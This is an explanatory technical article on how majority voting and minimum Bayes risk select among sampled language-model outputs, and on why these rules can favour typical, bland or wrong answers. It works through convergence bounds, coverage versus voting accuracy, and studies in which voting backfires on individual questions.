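# When consensus among sampled outputs selects typical, bland or wrong answers

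## What do majority voting and minimum Bayes risk select?

A large language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and software then picks one partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Many systems run a question several times and return the output on which the runs agree most. For short answers such as numbers, the usual rule is majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer. Translations and summaries rarely come out identical twice, so the usual rule for them is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection, which returns the output with the highest average similarity to the others.

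Majority voting and minimum Bayes risk both select outputs that are typical of the model. These are often good, but the rules can also discard a correct answer that only a minority of runs reached, select a bland text over a specific one, or select an error that most runs share.

### Sampling and temperature

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is:

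$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$, the model draws each token according to the probabilities it assigns. Lower temperatures favour more likely tokens. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$ have about 69% and 31% at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Repeating the draw until the model produces an end marker yields one complete output, or sample. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

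Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens when sampling. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that samples come from the distribution these combined settings produce, which may differ from the raw model's. The settings therefore partly determine which answers are typical, and changing the temperature can change which answer is most common.

### Voting on the final answer

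Models tend to do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a format called chain of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling several such chains and voting on their final answers, a method it called self-consistency.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a problem about the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer, 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Majority voting compares only the final answers, so both chains count as votes for 25 even though they share little wording.

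To count votes, a program has to find the answer in each output. Wang and colleagues prompted the models to finish with the words "The answer is", and for arithmetic their parser took the first number after that phrase. Later systems often also normalise answers, so that one half and 0.5 count as the same answer. Majority voting also needs rules for ties and for outputs with no readable answer.

Throwing away the reasoning has a simple mathematical meaning. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for a chain of reasoning and $a$ for a final answer. The model gives some probability to each pair of chain and answer, and the total for an answer is the sum over every chain that leads to it:

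$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$$

These totals make up the answer distribution. An answer can come first in it without any single chain being probable, provided enough different chains arrive there. Nobody can list all the chains, so self-consistency estimates the totals by counting. Given $m$ samples with extracted answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, it returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

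where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Strictly speaking this is a plurality vote, since the winner may have less than half of the samples, but "majority vote" is the common name.

A vote over a small number of samples can miss the model's most probable answer by chance. *PETS* (2026) defines the "self-consistency rate" as the probability that a vote over a given number of samples picks the same answer as a vote over unlimited samples. The rate does not measure whether that answer is correct. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong.

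### Minimum Bayes risk

MBR is older than large language models. Researchers used it in speech recognition before Kumar and Byrne (2004) applied it to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. It is based on the idea that some mistakes matter more than others. A translation with one clumsy word is nearly as useful as a perfect one, so a selection rule should score it almost as highly.

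The rule needs a utility function $u(y, h)$, a score for how similar a candidate $h$ is to another output $y$. It then picks the candidate with the highest expected score when $y$ varies according to the model's probabilities:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\,[\,u(y, h)\,]$$

Kumar and Byrne minimised an expected loss, which is the same thing with the sign reversed, and described the winner as a "consensus translation". Their candidates came from a list of the 1,000 best translations under an older kind of statistical model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, used random samples from a neural translation model instead, both as the candidates and as the texts to compare them with:

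$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1, \dots, y_S\}} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$$

In practice the system draws $S$ samples, scores each against all of them, and returns the one with the best average score. Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples and compared them using METEOR, an automatic score that normally measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Scoring $S$ samples this way takes $S^2$ comparisons, so 30 samples need 900.

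The calculation uses the model's other samples in place of human translations. The ideal rule would average over the texts that people would write. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derived an upper limit on how far the practical rule falls short of that ideal, for utility functions of a certain mathematical form. Part of the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. Another part depends on the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, and extra sampling does not reduce it.

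### Voting as a special case

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) explains that majority voting is MBR with a utility $u(y, h)$ that equals 1 when two outputs have the same final answer and 0 when they do not. A candidate's average score is then the fraction of samples that share its answer, which is its vote share. The candidate with the highest average therefore wins the vote.

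Exact match gives no credit for being close, so an answer of 24 is as far from 25 as an answer of 7,000 is. That suits a maths problem with one right answer but not translation, since two good translations of a sentence usually differ somewhere. If the exact-match test covers the whole text and not just the final answer, MBR becomes a search for the single most probable text. Kumar and Byrne called the loss used in this search "very harsh" because it penalises good translations that differ from the reference as heavily as poor ones.

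### Three things called "the mode"

In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. Writers on language models apply the word, or the idea, to three different things.

The first is the most probable whole text, which is often poor. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search for this text and ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. An approximate search that kept only ten candidates at a time scored 30.3, because it usually missed the most probable translation.

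Two effects produce this result. Each token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer translations tend to be less probable. A translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a total probability of about 1.2%. Good translations also split their probability among many wordings, while there is only one empty string. The empty string can therefore be the most probable single output and still be rare. In Eikema and Aziz's experiments, when it appeared at all among 1,000 samples, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

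Larger models also have this problem. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports exact searches on LLaMA-family models, in which the most probable response was often empty or a repetition of the prompt. The non-empty ones were often high quality, and for the base LLaMA model most of them answered factual questions that have only one answer. When a request is more open-ended, the probability of a good response is split among more wordings.

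The second object is the most probable final answer, which majority voting estimates. Probability is split among many whole texts, but summing over chains of reasoning largely corrects for this, since every chain that reaches 25 adds to the total for 25. It makes sense to reserve the word "mode" for this most probable answer.

The third is the most central output, the one most similar to the rest, which MBR selects when it uses a graded utility function. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions and mapped them as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. Responses further from the centre tended to have lower MBR scores, with a correlation of −0.57 when they kept two dimensions of the map and −0.85 when they kept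 ten. Distance from the centre correlated only weakly with a response's probability, so a central response is not necessarily a probable one.

In an invented example, all three give different answers. A user asks how many minutes a bus journey takes, and the model can produce only seven different outputs. One gives 10 minutes, three give 30 in different words, and three give 40. Similarity is 1 for equal times and falls linearly to 0 for times 30 minutes apart.

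| Final answer | Number of wordings | Probability of each wording | Total probability | Average similarity to a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.37 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 12% | 36% | 0.70 |
| 40 minutes | 3 | 13% | 39% | 0.63 |

The most probable whole text gives 10 minutes. With enough samples, majority voting returns 40. MBR returns 30, which has fewer votes than 40 but is closer on average to the outputs. None of these calculations uses the true journey time, so any of the three answers could be right.

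### Why use consensus at all?

Consensus is easy to set up. Anyone who can run a model repeatedly can take a vote among its outputs, without an answer key or a reward model (a second model trained to score outputs).

Majority voting also removes scattered errors. Wang and colleagues conjectured that correct chains of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do, since there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over twelve wrong answers. A single sample will probably be wrong, but a large vote will almost always be right because each wrong answer has only a 5% chance. If one wrong answer instead has a 45% chance, a large vote will almost always be wrong. The case for voting therefore depends on the assumption that samples disagree when a model is unsure, which Althoubi (2026) spells out in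 *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Practitioners often take this assumption for granted, and according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), they usually treat voting as a safe way to improve accuracy.

Early results encouraged that view. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Newer models have little room to improve on tests they nearly master. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 models gained only 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, and 1.6 on the maths set MATH-500. Loo used a second model to pick the consensus answer instead of simply counting the answers.

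To measure how often a vote misses a correct answer that was sampled, researchers compare its accuracy with coverage, which *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. Coverage is also called pass@k, where $k$ is the number of samples. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being correct, at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. A correct answer with a probability of just 5% therefore has a 98% chance of appearing among 80 samples, but it will almost never win a vote against a much more common answer.

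Turning coverage into correct answers takes a verifier, a check outside the vote that marks each answer right or wrong, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. Brown and colleagues found that one model's coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250.

Most questions come with no such check, so the system has to choose by some other rule. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 samples for each of 120 competition maths questions from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, which had the best single-sample accuracy of the 20 configurations they tested on those questions. Single samples were correct 75.56% of the time. Choosing the most probable whole text among the 80 gave 77.50%, and majority voting gave 78.33%. Coverage was 91.67%, so for roughly one question in eight the samples included a correct answer but majority voting chose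 a wrong one.

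## When do more samples make the vote worse?

A larger vote is more likely to return the model's most probable answer. Extra samples therefore improve the vote on questions where that answer is correct and eventually make it worse on the others. Most benchmarks contain both kinds of question, so the overall score can rise, level off or fall as the vote grows.

### What the vote converges to

Take one question, and let $p_1$ be the probability of the mode and $p_2$ the probability of the runner-up. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples giving each answer approaches that answer's probability as the number of samples grows. Once every share is off by less than half the gap $p_1 - p_2$, the mode has the largest share and wins the vote. Voting accuracy on this question therefore tends to 1 if the mode is correct and to 0 if it is not, regardless of the correct answer's exact probability.

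Exact ties are the exception. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, proved that if the correct answer is tied as the model's most likely answer and the program breaks tied votes at random, accuracy tends to one divided by the number of tied answers as samples are added. In their tests of six models on maths and school science, with a simple chain-of-thought prompt, such ties occurred on less than 1% of questions. The most likely answer was wrong on 8.6% of questions for Gemini-1.5-Flash, the best of the six, and on 28.2% for LLaMA-3-8B.

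Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that as samples are added, voting accuracy on a benchmark converges to the fraction of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct, and that the expected gap shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated this limit for 11 open-weight models from at least 80 samples per question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it was 90% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, so by that estimate voting would still get a tenth of the questions wrong however many samples were added.

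### A worked example

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong answers share the other 0.6. At the extremes, the wrong samples either all give the same answer or never agree with each other.

| Samples | Voting accuracy, wrong answers all the same | Voting accuracy, wrong answers all different | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.496 | 0.784 |
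| 5 | 0.317 | 0.715 | 0.922 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.972 | 0.996 |

Suppose each of three samples is correct with probability 0.4. If there is only one possible wrong answer, the correct answer needs at least two votes, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$. If the wrong answers all differ, two correct votes still win, but one correct vote now produces a three-way tie. Exactly one sample is correct with probability $3 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.432$, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer a third of the time. This adds 0.144, for a total of 0.496.

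With five samples, if all the wrong ones give the same answer, the correct answer needs at least three votes. The probability of this is $10 \times 0.4^3 \times 0.6^2 + 5 \times 0.4^4 \times 0.6 + 0.4^5 = 0.317$. If the wrong answers all differ, two votes are enough, and the probability of getting at least two is 0.663. A single correct vote, which has probability 0.259, produces a five-way tie, and breaking that tie at random adds another 0.052 to the probability of choosing the correct answer.

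Coverage is the same in both cases because it depends only on the 0.4. Adding a second sample doesn't change the accuracy in either case, because a coin toss decides between two samples that disagree.

Real questions fall between the extremes, where results from the first few samples can be misleading. Suppose the correct answer still has a 40% share, one wrong answer has 45%, and the remaining 15% is scattered over answers that never repeat. Accuracy rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.415 with three and 0.447 with five, because the scattered errors are outvoted first. With more samples, the leading wrong answer slowly comes to win most votes, and accuracy falls to about 0.29 with 100 samples and about 0.04 with 1,000.

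### How many samples it takes

The speed of convergence depends on how close the top two answers are. To see how, score each sample +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and let $S_n$ be the total after $n$ samples. The runner-up can only win or tie if $S_n \le 0$. Whenever that happens, $e^{-tS_n}$ is at least 1 for any positive $t$, so the probability of it happening is at most the average of $e^{-tS_n}$:

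$$P(S_n \le 0) \le \left(1 - p_1 - p_2 + p_1 e^{-t} + p_2 e^{t}\right)^n$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $e^t = \sqrt{p_1/p_2}$, which gives

$$P(S_n \le 0) \le \left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right)^n \le e^{-n(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2}.$$

This bound covers one rival. Summing it over every rival works badly for language models, which can produce very many different answers. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by grouping the rare answers together. Their bound on the probability of missing the mode has the same exponent, apart from a correction that vanishes as $n$ grows. They call $m = (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2$ the margin.

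The simplified bound requires $\log(1/\delta)/m$ samples to keep the error below $\delta$. An earlier bound required $2\log(1/\delta)/(p_1 - p_2)^2$, which is never smaller. The table compares the two bounds for an error of 5%.

| Probabilities of the top two answers | Margin | Samples, newer bound | Samples, earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 5% | 0.167 | 18 | 49 |
| 60% and 20% | 0.107 | 28 | 38 |
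| 40% and 30% | 0.0072 | 418 | 600 |
| 45% and 40% | 0.0015 | 2,036 | 2,397 |

Both columns give sample counts that are guaranteed to be enough, so the true requirement is lower. For 45% against 40%, a normal approximation puts it at about 920 samples. Most systems draw far fewer, so the result of a typical vote on a close question is partly luck.

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on four model-benchmark pairs, estimating each question's margin from 100 samples. The margin correlated strongly with how fast the vote settled (coefficients between 0.86 and 1.00), and the votes settled somewhat faster than the bound requires. Votes settle on the mode even when it is wrong, and the same margin then governs how quickly the chance of a correct vote disappears.

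### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes competence, meaning that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option, and independence, meaning that one voter's being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, that probability falls toward 0 as the group grows, so the best group size is one.

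When repeated sampling from one model makes the vote worse, the competence assumption has failed. The independence assumption still holds for any given question, because the software draws each sample separately. Bay and Yearick (2026) tested independence in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had answered 500 maths problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than sampling noise, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007. But every sample comes from the same answer distribution, so if that distribution favours a wrong answer, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

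It is easy to blame correlation anyway. When Bay and Yearick pooled all 500 problems, the correlation between two samples on the same problem was 0.40, simply because some problems are harder than others. That matters for anyone estimating a benchmark score, who learns more from new problems than from repeated attempts at old ones. It does not explain why a vote on a single question stalls. (Polling several different models raises a separate difficulty, since they may favour the same wrong answers.)

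When a vote is among many answers, the correct one can also win with less than Condorcet's threshold of one half. The Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet voting accuracy levelled off at 45%, after about 64 samples. The difference comes from problems where the correct answer had less than half of the probability but was still more likely than any single wrong answer, because the errors were scattered.

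### Why a benchmark score can rise and then fall

A benchmark score is the average of many questions' accuracy curves, some of which approach 1 as the number of samples grows, while others approach 0. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

| Samples | Accuracy on the 90% questions | Accuracy on the 40% questions | Benchmark score |
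|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.623 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

The score peaks at three samples. Someone who tested only one and three samples would conclude that voting helps, even though a large vote scores well below a single sample.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out exactly which curves are possible with two answers. The starting point is a formula for what two more votes do. If the model is right with probability $q$ and $A_k$ is the accuracy of a vote over $k$ samples, then

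$$A_{2n+3} - A_{2n+1} = \binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}\,(2q-1).$$

Two more votes can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by one vote, which is why the formula is short. The factor $2q-1$ sets the direction of the change, upwards if $q$ is above one half and downwards if it is below. The factor $q(1-q)$ determines how long the change continues as votes are added. It is largest when $q$ is near one half, so extra votes continue to matter for much longer on questions where the model is almost evenly split than on clear ones.

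In the table, $q(1-q)$ is 0.09 for the first group of questions and 0.24 for the second. Going from one sample to three raises accuracy by 0.072 on the first group and lowers it by 0.048 on the second. Going from three to five raises it by only 0.019 on the first group and lowers it by 0.035 on the second, so average accuracy starts to fall.

The score can also dip and then recover, as it does when each sample has a 10% chance of being correct on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the other half. With chances of 30% and 70%, the score stays at one half for any number of samples because the gains and losses cancel. Liu also constructs a mixture whose score changes direction infinitely often. In the two-answer case, records with 15 samples per question determine the accuracy of votes of up to 15 samples, but not of larger votes without further assumptions.

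Adding samples has made voting less accurate in some experiments. Liu cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell. Feng and colleagues found similar behaviour with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. But for a Llama model on GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer, voting error fell steadily. They suggest that a multiple-choice format concentrates errors in a few options, so a wrong answer is more likely to get the most votes. Komiyama and colleagues report that, across datasets, voting accuracy generally increases with the number of samples.

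### Why the gains slow down

On a single question the error shrinks exponentially, yet benchmark scores improve much more slowly. Feng and colleagues explain the difference by the spread of margins. Consider only the questions whose mode is correct, and let $\rho(m)$ be the density of margins among them. Approximating the error on each question by $e^{-mn}$, the average error after $n$ samples is

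$$\text{error}(n) = \int_0^1 e^{-mn}\,\rho(m)\,dm.$$

After $n$ samples, questions with margins well above $1/n$ are practically settled. The remaining error comes from the close ones, so it depends on how many questions have margins near zero. The margin $m$ is the square of $\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}$. If that difference is spread evenly near zero, the density of $m$ there is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the error then takes four times as many samples. The exponent of this power law depends on the benchmark, and one with few close questions improves faster.

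The power law describes how the vote approaches its limit as samples are added. Some error remains at that limit because the vote still gets questions wrong when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Drawing the same number of samples for every question is therefore wasteful. Feng and colleagues calculate that if the margins were known in advance, the best allocation would make the error shrink roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the average number of samples per question. Part of this improvement comes from giving up on the questions with the smallest margins. Their practical method, which decides where to spend samples as the answers come in, needed 6.8 times fewer samples on average than ordinary self-consistency. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling a question once the evidence that the most common answer so far is the true mode passes a threshold. For GPT-OSS-20B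 on MATH-500, an average of three samples did as well as a fixed ten, and about ten did as well as a fixed hundred.

These methods reach the same limit with fewer samples. They don't distinguish a correct mode from a wrong one, so they also stop early when nearly all samples share the same error.

### Why counting correct samples is not enough

Many evaluations record only whether each sample was right, which is enough to calculate coverage but generally not voting accuracy. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored responses to a question, eight of them correct. Nine of the 20 are drawn at random for a vote, with ties broken at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. Coverage, the chance that the nine include a correct response, is 99.9% in both cases.

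These two figures are the lowest and highest possible accuracies. The lowest is the probability that $R$, the number of correct responses among the $k$ drawn, is more than half of $k$, plus half the probability that it is exactly half. The highest is the probability that $R$ is at least two, plus $1/k$ times the probability that it is one.

The records may not even show whether a larger vote helps. In another example from Gui and colleagues, two of seven stored responses are correct and the other five give at most three different wrong answers. If the wrong responses split 2, 2 and 1, going from three votes to all seven raises accuracy by about 4 percentage points. If all five agree, it lowers accuracy by 14 points, and if they split 3, 1 and 1, it lowers accuracy by 28. Storing the answers themselves removes this uncertainty, because their counts determine the exact accuracy for every vote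 size up to the number stored.

The same gap in information can lead a developer to choose the wrong prompt. Liu and colleagues compare two prompting methods on one GSM8K question. An elaborate prompt, which asks the model to identify the relevant principles first, gives the correct answer 64% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 1% of the time. A plain request to think step by step gives the correct answer 60% of the time and two wrong answers 20% of the time each. When voting over three samples, the elaborate prompt still leads by 70.9% to 69.6%, but with five the plain prompt leads by 76.9% to 75.7% because its errors are split evenly. Across their six models, the plain prompt had the highest average accuracy once the votes were large enough.

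### Diverse samples and sharpened samples

Making the samples more varied, for example by raising the temperature or rewording the prompt, fixes a large vote that picks a wrong answer only if the correct answer becomes the most common one. Added variety tends to raise coverage, since even an unlikely correct answer usually turns up among enough samples. But on some questions it might make a correct answer with a narrow lead less likely than a wrong one, and a large vote would then pick the wrong answer.

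Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, varied GPT-4o-mini's prompts by inserting ideas from a pool of four models. With 100 samples per problem, coverage rose from 73% to 79% on problems from the MATH benchmark and from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when they used majority voting on MATH, the varied prompts did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling.

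More varied samples should help the vote when they take more votes from the leading wrong answer than from the correct one. Bay and Yearick predict that sampling settings that produce more varied answers will raise the level at which voting stops improving, and they describe a test of this but did not run it. A weak model may give correct answers too rarely for any setting to help. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model classify chemical reactions. Majority voting never scored above 6.9% at any temperature they tried, while always guessing the most common class would have scored 31.9%.

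The opposite approach, concentrating the samples on outputs the model already finds likely, can also hurt the vote. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete output to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three chains of reasoning with probabilities of 12% each lead to the correct answer, one chain with 20% leads to a wrong answer, and the remaining 44% is spread evenly over 44 other chains with different answers. The correct answer has a total probability of 36%, so it wins a large vote. Cubing the probabilities raises the correct answer to 39% and the wrong answer to 60%, because the wrong answer has the single most probable chain. Each sample is now slightly more likely to be correct, so coverage rises, but a large vote picks the wrong answer.

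Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in real models. In a representative setting, raising probabilities to the fourth power gave correct answers more total probability but reduced their lead over the most probable wrong answer. Across three models and three benchmarks, self-consistency's accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

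## How often is a correct answer found and then outvoted?

As more answers are sampled, the accuracy of majority voting stops improving long before coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, saw this with Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on maths. On the MATH benchmark, voting over 64 samples reached 97% of the accuracy of much larger votes, while coverage kept rising. With 256 samples per problem, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% by vote and had a coverage of 84.5%. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but majority voting and two methods based on reward models each gained less than one percentage point.

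A vote can only return an answer that some sample gave. Subtracting voting accuracy from coverage therefore gives the share of questions on which the correct answer appeared but was outvoted, which was 41% for Minerva. On another 16%, the correct answer never appeared, so no method of choosing among the samples could have helped.

### How most questions can get worse while the average improves

*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, by Utkarsh Bahuguna, measures how voting affects accuracy on individual questions. Two small models without special training in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. The questions cover graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. Voting "backfires" on a question if a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample.

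Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions, then recorded predictions and thresholds before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting would backfire on at least a third of questions for both models. On those 151 questions, it backfired on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Over all 198 questions, the rates were 56.6% for Qwen (95% confidence interval 49.5–63.6%) and 65.7% for Llama (59.1–71.7%). Chemistry had the highest rates and biology the lowest, though only 19 questions were in biology.

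Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both results are possible because voting lowers accuracy a little on many questions and raises it a lot on a few. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, the correct answer has a probability of 20% and one wrong answer is more likely, while on the other four the correct answer has a probability of 55%. A single sample is right 34% of the time on average. A large vote gets the first six questions wrong and the other four right, so it scores 40%. Accuracy falls by 20 points on each of the six questions and rises by 45 points on each of the four. In the real data, Qwen's largest loss on any question was 47 points and its largest gain was 66.

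The improvement in the average also depended on the choice of questions. On the 151 held-out questions, which were harder than the first 47, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting.

The backfire rate measures how often a model finds a correct answer and then loses it in the vote. With a fixed set of 64 samples, the vote does worse than a single sample exactly when the vote is wrong and at least one of the 64 is right. Qwen's vote was right on 73 questions and backfired on 112, and the correct answer never appeared on the other 13. Llama's vote was right on 62 and backfired on 130, and the correct answer never appeared on the other 6.

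These counts probably overstate how often the models could work out the correct answer. A model guessing at random among four options would almost certainly pick the correct one at least once in 64 tries. Llama's single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its outvoted correct answers may have been guesses. Qwen's result is stronger evidence, as Bahuguna acknowledges.

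### Signals that failed to identify the harmful votes

A system that knew which questions voting hurts could take a single sample on those and vote on the rest. Someone who used the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would reach 48.6% accuracy with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same samples determine both the choice and the score. Bahuguna estimates a realistic improvement over a single sample of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Three signals that need no answer key failed to achieve this improvement.

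The first was agreement. The rule drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 points below always voting over 64. None of the 22 settings that Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better. This is partly because a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer when six of eight samples agree. The rule therefore mostly saves samples, using 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the winning answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

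The second signal was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The rule skipped the large vote when the average entropy of four samples was low. On the 151 held-out questions, the rule matched the full vote to within about 0.1 points for both models. The cause is clearer for this signal, which mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Qwen's chains of reasoning averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. In a subset of samples, average entropy was 0.2232 over the whole chain and 0.2237 without the answer, while the answer token alone averaged 0.0536.

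Bahuguna then compared the probability of the answer letter Qwen chose with that of the next most likely letter. On 69 questions set aside for this test, even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically at least 780 million times as likely as the next. The preceding reasoning appears to settle the answer before the model writes the letter.

When Bahuguna pooled all the questions, this margin was very large for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. Within a single question the difference disappeared (−1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to +2.2). The margin therefore helps a little in identifying easy questions, but does not detectably help in choosing among conflicting samples. Bahuguna did not build a selection rule on it, and it might still be useful in a more elaborate rule.

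The study covers one benchmark and two small models, and the margin results come from Qwen alone. The registered prediction was that the agreement rule would capture at most 10% of the possible gain. It passed, but the confidence intervals ran from about −90% to +70%, so the result ruled out little. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models through a commercial service, but one was unavailable and the other two often used up their output limit before answering. Althoubi later compared a single model with and without a chain of reasoning. Reasoning concentrated the errors, but it also left 2.7 times fewer problems on which the spread of answers decides the vote.

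### What the model can produce and what the vote returns

Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and voting accuracy the "identifiability gap". In their Llama-3.2-1B records, voting accuracy levelled off at 45%, while coverage reached 88% with 256 samples. The correct answer appeared but was outvoted on 43% of the maths problems, and never appeared on 12%.

The gap is smaller on easier problems. Bay and Yearick also reanalysed the GSM8K samples that Brown and colleagues released. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had complete coverage but a voting accuracy of 87%. The 70-billion-parameter version had a voting accuracy of 97%.

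All such figures depend on the number of samples. Drawing more samples can turn up a correct answer that was missing before but still loses the vote, often without changing what the system returns. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) reports this pattern for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 441 hard geometry problems. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 60.3% to 68.9%. The accuracy of a vote weighted by a second model, trained to judge the answers, rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

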